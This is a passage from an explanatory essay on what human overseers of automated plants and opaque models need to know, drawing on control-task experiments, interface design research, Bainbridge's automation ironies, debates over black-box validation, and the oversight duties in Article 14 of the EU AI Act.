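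In the best-known of these tests, the plant is a sugar factory. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, compared how well people controlled such systems with how well they answered written questions about them. On each turn, the volunteer chooses the number of workers and sees how much sugar the factory produces. The rule, which the volunteer does not see, is

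P[t] = 2W[t] − P[t−1]

P is the output in thousands of tons and W is the workforce in hundreds. Both run from 1 to 12, and the program changes any result outside that range to the nearest limit. On about two-thirds of turns, it also moves the output up or down by 1 at random. The target is 9, but 8 and 10 also count as hits.

The rule is short, but few people would expect a factory to follow it. Suppose the last output was 5 and the volunteer hires 900 workers, the number that keeps output at 9 once it is there. Without the random changes, output goes to 12, then 6, and keeps alternating between the two. To hit the target from any starting point, the volunteer has to choose W = (9 + P)/2, where P is the last output. This gives 700 workers after an output of 5 and 900 after an output of 9, so the factory needs more workers after a high output than after a low one.

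Practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control, unless they also had to talk through their decisions as they made them. Dienes and Berry (1997) describe the same gap in their review of later work, where people learned to reach and hold a target but could not describe in their own words how to make the decisions.

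### What the good controllers had seen

Berry and Broadbent concluded that people have two ways of learning, one of which gives them little they can report. Part of their evidence was that people who controlled the system better tended to answer questions about it worse. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, proposed a simpler explanation for that finding. People who soon find the target stay near it, so they see fewer of the 144 combinations of last output and workforce than people who keep missing it. The questions cover the whole range, so poor performers may have an advantage in answering them.

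Buchner and colleagues gave 38 students two blocks of 30 turns. They hit the target 7.6 times on average in the first block and 9.1 times in the second, compared with three or four for random choices. In the second block, students who had seen more combinations tended to hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answer more questions correctly (0.37). Overall, the students correctly answered 56% of the questions about combinations they had seen and 39% of the others.

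In their second experiment, varied experience was evidently not enough by itself. Half of the 81 students had a new target in every block. As expected, they met more combinations than the students with a constant target (39.5 on average against 31.1), but they answered fewer of the 24 questions correctly (8.2 against 9.7).

Someone could control the factory without knowing the rule, just by remembering what worked. *Approaches to Cognitive Modeling in Dynamic Systems Control* (2017) describes a computer model of the volunteers that stores each situation with the action taken and its result, and reuses actions that led to the target in similar situations. It matches human performance closely, although it contains no causal knowledge and would have trouble with unfamiliar conditions. If the target changed from 9 to 4, a person who knew the rule could work out at once that 500 workers are needed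 when the current output is 6, while a person who only remembered what had worked for 9 would have to start learning again.

What people learn also depends on what they are trying to do. Geddes (1997), in *The effects of learning goals on implicit and explicit learning*, used a version of the task with the same kind of rule, in which the volunteer responds to the moods of a computerised person called Clegg. One group had to bring Clegg to a particular mood and keep him there, another had to find the pattern in his behaviour, and a third had to do both. The results were:

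| Goal | Questions the group could answer |
|---|---|
| Control Clegg | Those about situations they had met |
| Find the pattern | Those about familiar and new situations, and many could state the rule |
| Both | Only those about situations in which their own action had worked |

The people who looked for the pattern could also apply it to a simplified sugar factory. Plant operators usually have both goals, since they have to keep the output on target and people hope they will learn how the plant works as they do so. In Geddes's experiment, that combination produced the narrowest knowledge, which is a problem for the third premise.

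The experiments are short, whereas a real operator may have years to learn. Geddes cites work by William Stanley and colleagues in which people wrote down advice for newcomers as they played. The advice helped only when it came from people who had played more than 570 turns. Experience can therefore give people knowledge they can pass on, though gaining that knowledge takes much longer than learning to do the job.

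### Teaching the mechanism first

Researchers can also teach people how a device works and test whether they operate it better. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, did this using a panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two buttons and four lights. The task was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned ten procedures for the panel, eight of them for malfunctions.

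Half of them learned the procedures by rote. The others first learned that the panel fired the phasers of the starship *Enterprise*. Power flowed from the ship to an energy booster and on to two accumulators, and the knob determined which accumulator supplied the phasers. They had a diagram and had to pass a test on it before continuing.

| | Mechanism first | Rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 s | 270 s |
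| Correct responses over three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts used after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |

Learning the mechanism took 19 minutes and saved less than 13 minutes over the ten procedures, so rote learning is quicker for someone who only needs those procedures. But in a second experiment, where people had to work out the procedures themselves, those who knew the mechanism did so in almost the shortest possible time. The others eventually found equally correct procedures by trial and error, which is harmless on a laboratory panel but could be very expensive in a chemical plant.

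Phasers do not exist, so the people who benefited had learned a fictional mechanism, but they knew which part supplies which. Kieras concluded in a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, that knowledge of a device helps because people can work out the exact procedures from it, and that the device's overall function and general principles do not matter for this. The understanding that helps an operator may thus be quite shallow by a physicist's standards.

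The people who knew the mechanism did not always use that knowledge either. In one malfunction, the light for the main accumulator was on but the phasers would not fire. The diagram showed that the fault had to be in the phasers, so trying the other accumulator was pointless. A week later, only 11% of the mechanism group and 21% of the rote group responded correctly. Most people in both groups tried the other accumulator anyway. Another mistake, more typical of the mechanism group, was to conclude that the device could not work without first pressing the button to check. This accounted for 28% of the mechanism group's errors and 5% of the rote group's.

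### Putting the balance on the screen

If people do not reliably work out the consequences of a mechanism, a display can show them some of those consequences. The engineer Kim Vicente tested this idea in *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, using a simulated plant called DURESS in which operators have to supply heated water from two reservoirs. An ordinary display shows the pipes, valves and readings. Vicente's display also shows the physical processes in the plant, such as how much water and energy enter and leave each reservoir.

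Suppose 10 litres a minute flow into a reservoir and 8 flow out, but the level stays the same. Two litres a minute are missing, so there is probably a leak. The ordinary display also shows all these numbers, but the operator has to think of subtracting them. The functional display shows the gap directly. In effect, it shows the operator a small grey-box model and its residual.

People diagnosed faults better with the functional display in Vicente's experiment. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* followed people for six months as they started up, tuned and shut down a later version of the plant and dealt with routine and unusual faults. The functional display generally helped them find faults too, although there were only six participants. Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Vicente reported in 1998 that the display led to well-organised knowledge only in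 the operators who reflected on what they saw. Others could end up with shallow knowledge and perform poorly.

A calculated balance also depends on its sensors. If the software estimates the outflow from the position of a valve, and the pipe behind the valve is partly blocked, the screen will show more water than the calculated flows can account for. Diagnosis becomes less accurate when a display calculates such quantities from distant measurements.

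### The cases that automation leaves to people

The volunteers in these experiments controlled the system themselves, whereas the operator of an automated plant mostly watches. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a problem. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, so the operator has to handle the unusual cases, which are also the hardest. Automation also removes the routine work through which operators used to gain skill and knowledge of the plant.

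Watching is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She warns that the first automated plants might look safer than they were, because their operators had learned the work by hand and the next generation would not have.

Good control can hide the problem that the operator is supposed to notice. Suppose it is 10 °C outside and a thermostat is holding our room at 20 °C with an average of 2 kW. Somebody leaves a window open, which halves R. The thermostat now runs the heater continuously at its full 4 kW, and the room stays at 20 °C. A caretaker who checks the temperature every day sees nothing wrong. Weeks later it is 5 °C outside, and the room cools towards 15 °C with the heater already at its limit. The caretaker then has to take over with no spare heating power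 and without knowing when the trouble began.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She argued for this rather than testing it by experiment, and how fast knowledge fades will depend on the plant and on how often people practise. But if she is right, the third premise becomes less true as control improves, because an operator whose controller never fails has very few chances to learn how the plant behaves without it.

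### Six acts of oversight

Not everything an overseer does requires the same knowledge. Someone may only watch the outputs, or may have a validated black-box model, a grey-box model or comprehension of the mechanism. Six acts make different demands:

| Act | What is usually enough | When it stops being enough |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and limits | Output monitoring, with knowledge of what the outputs mean for people | The danger lies in something that nobody measures |
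| Noticing that the system has left its tested range | A validated black box, with a record of the conditions in which it passed its tests | The change is in something the record leaves out |
| Finding the cause of a failure | A grey-box model that describes the parts separately, or a classifier for familiar faults | The true cause is not among the candidates |
| Foreseeing an untried intervention | A grey-box model that contains the quantity the intervention changes | The intervention brings in a new mechanism |
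| Taking over | Practised skill | The plant is in a state that the person has never had to control |
| Answering to others | Test results and records, to show that relying on the system was reasonable | People want to know why it failed and whether it will fail again |

The right limit for a system can depend on physics as well as preference. Suppose the owner of an empty house sets the thermostat to 5 °C to keep the water pipes from freezing. One pipe runs through the outer wall, with half of the wall's thermal resistance on each side, so its temperature is halfway between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. When it is −9 °C outside, the pipe is at −2 °C, even though the thermostat is keeping the house at 5 °C. To prevent freezing in this weather, the thermostat would have to be set above 9 °C. A perfect model of the indoor air temperature would not have helped, because the owner's mistake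 was about how that temperature affects the pipe.

Output monitoring is also a poor way to notice new conditions, as the open window shows. The caretaker would have done much better to watch the heating power. A black-box model fitted to the room under normal conditions would have predicted 2 kW for that weather, but the heater was using 4 kW. That difference is enough to justify calling for help, but not to tell whether the cause is an open window or a faulty heater.

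If an untried intervention is cheap and reversible, the people responsible can often test it on a small scale, and even a black-box model is enough. Otherwise, somebody has to know which part of the model the intervention affects. A grey-box model can predict the effect of doubling R, but not that new windows will also reduce draughts or that a more airtight house may become damp.

Understanding a system is least adequate when someone has to take over control of it. Berry and Broadbent's volunteers did not control the systems better after instruction alone, so the person needs practice, preferably in a simulator that includes the unusual cases. Stopping the system may take no skill, but it is still an intervention, and whoever has the authority to do it needs to know what will happen next. For example, if someone switches off the heating when it is 20 °C indoors and −9 °C outside, the pipe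 in the wall reaches freezing point after about nine and a half hours.

People who must answer to others for a system can cite its good record to justify the decision to use it, but that record can't explain a particular accident. An owner who asks why the pipe burst wants information about the wall, which the thermostat's excellent record doesn't provide.

### The case for leaving the box closed

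Several of these acts need little or no comprehension, and some writers think overseers can generally do without it. The British management theorist Stafford Beer argued in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) that a manager does not have to enter a black box to understand what it does or to regulate it. He started from Ashby's point that a regulator has to cope with the variety of the system it regulates, meaning the number of states that system can be in. A workshop with 40 machines, each either on or off, has about a trillion states. No manager could follow them all, but a manager can watch what goes in and comes out, adjust the inputs, and leave the rest to the workshop.

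Nearly every large organisation works this way, so it cannot be entirely wrong. But Beer's manager can leave the box closed partly because there are people inside it. If output drops, the manager can ask the foreman, who knows which machine broke. An opaque controller has nobody inside to ask. The comparison supports the view that the person at the top need not understand the mechanism, as long as they can ask somebody who does.

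Alex London (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it relieves pain, and that they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders although its mechanism remains uncertain. They were right to do so because there was good evidence that the drugs worked. But theories about mechanisms have often led doctors to recommend treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that careful validation matters more than explanation when theory is weak, and he applies this to opaque diagnostic software too.

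The history of medicine supports him, and so does Anaximander's theory of the moon. However, a drug trial is a more demanding test than most black-box models have to pass. In a randomised trial, researchers decide who gets the drug, so the result shows what happens when somebody intervenes. The network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk had only passed a test on records. A trial in which it decided who went home would have exposed the mistake, but would have seriously harmed patients. An overseer who wants to rely on a black box as doctors rely on aspirin needs evidence of the same quality, from the intended kind of use.

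### When tests are not enough

How much evidence is enough depends on what is at stake. Suppose that relying on a system gains B when it works and costs L when it fails. With a probability p that it works, relying on it is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which gives

p > L/(B + L)

If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, p has to be above 50%. If it does 99 times as much, p has to be above 99%, and if it does 9,999 times as much, above 99.99%.

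Testing can establish the second of these figures but hardly the third. When a system has passed n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. At one test a day, it would take about 300 tests, or ten months, to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 tests, or 82 years, to show that it is below 0.01%. The result holds only for conditions like those of the tests.

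Knowledge of a mechanism can sometimes replace the missing tests. A 4 kW heater in a room with R = 5 K/kW cannot keep the room more than 20 K above the outdoor temperature, whatever its controller does. An owner who understands the room can fit a fuse that cuts the power when it gets too hot, without inspecting the controller. This may be the most practical arrangement for many plants, although someone has to recheck the limit when the walls get new insulation.

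Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis when the error would have consequences. Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that when this risk is greater, anyone who wants to explain something with an opaque model needs both stronger outside evidence connecting the model to its subject and more transparency. We need the transparency to make sure that the dependencies we infer from the model are the ones it really uses.

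The second demand was not part of Sullivan's earlier argument that opacity itself is seldom the main obstacle. She illustrates it with the network that guessed sexual orientation from faces. People have long used theories like the one its developers proposed to justify discrimination. Mistakenly accepting this one could do a lot of harm, so the network needs much closer inspection than one that reads handwritten digits. Inspection tools may not be good enough for this. Sullivan notes that a map of the influential parts of an image can look the same for two different classifications.

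More data will not always resolve doubts about the outside evidence either. Sullivan discusses a study of racial bias in American police stops that relied on the race each officer had recorded. The researchers thought that asking drivers their race, or having someone else judge it from their licence photographs, might introduce fewer errors. The choice of which record to treat as the truth affects whether the model detects any bias, and it is partly a social and political choice.

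Sullivan limits her argument to explanation and understanding, and grants that transparency may matter less for using a model in some high-stakes settings. Her argument therefore applies to oversight tasks that consist of explaining, such as finding the cause of a failure or telling others why it happened, but it does not show that every dangerous system must be transparent before anyone uses it. London's argument is strongest when someone has to decide whether to use a system that has passed good trials, and weakest when the system has just done something that no trial included.

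### Models too large to comprehend

A grey-box model can be as hard to follow as a large finite-element simulation, so requiring one would not guarantee understanding. In a model of a plant with 200 components, an engineer may be able to explain each equation in a minute, but 19,900 pairs of components might affect each other, not counting larger groups.

The grey-box model still has an advantage because people can divide it up. One engineer can know the pumps and another the heaters, and when something goes wrong they can look at the relevant part. Zhu and colleagues analysed the power grid in this way. A network cannot be divided like this if its states have no fixed meaning. But a team's knowledge helps only if its members can reach each other in time and someone knows whom to ask.

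### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

European law already contains a list of what overseers should be able to do. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Providers have to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

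- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
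- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as heating supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation.

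Article 14 does not require overseers to understand how a system works internally. The capacities and limitations they need to know are what the system can do and where it fails, and they can learn many of these from test results. The article covers noticing problems and taking over quite thoroughly, but covers finding causes and predicting the effects of untried interventions in much less detail. Its requirement that the system can be stopped safely may be the hardest to meet without knowledge of the plant. For example, a district-heating operator who presses the stop button in January has to know how long the pipes will last.
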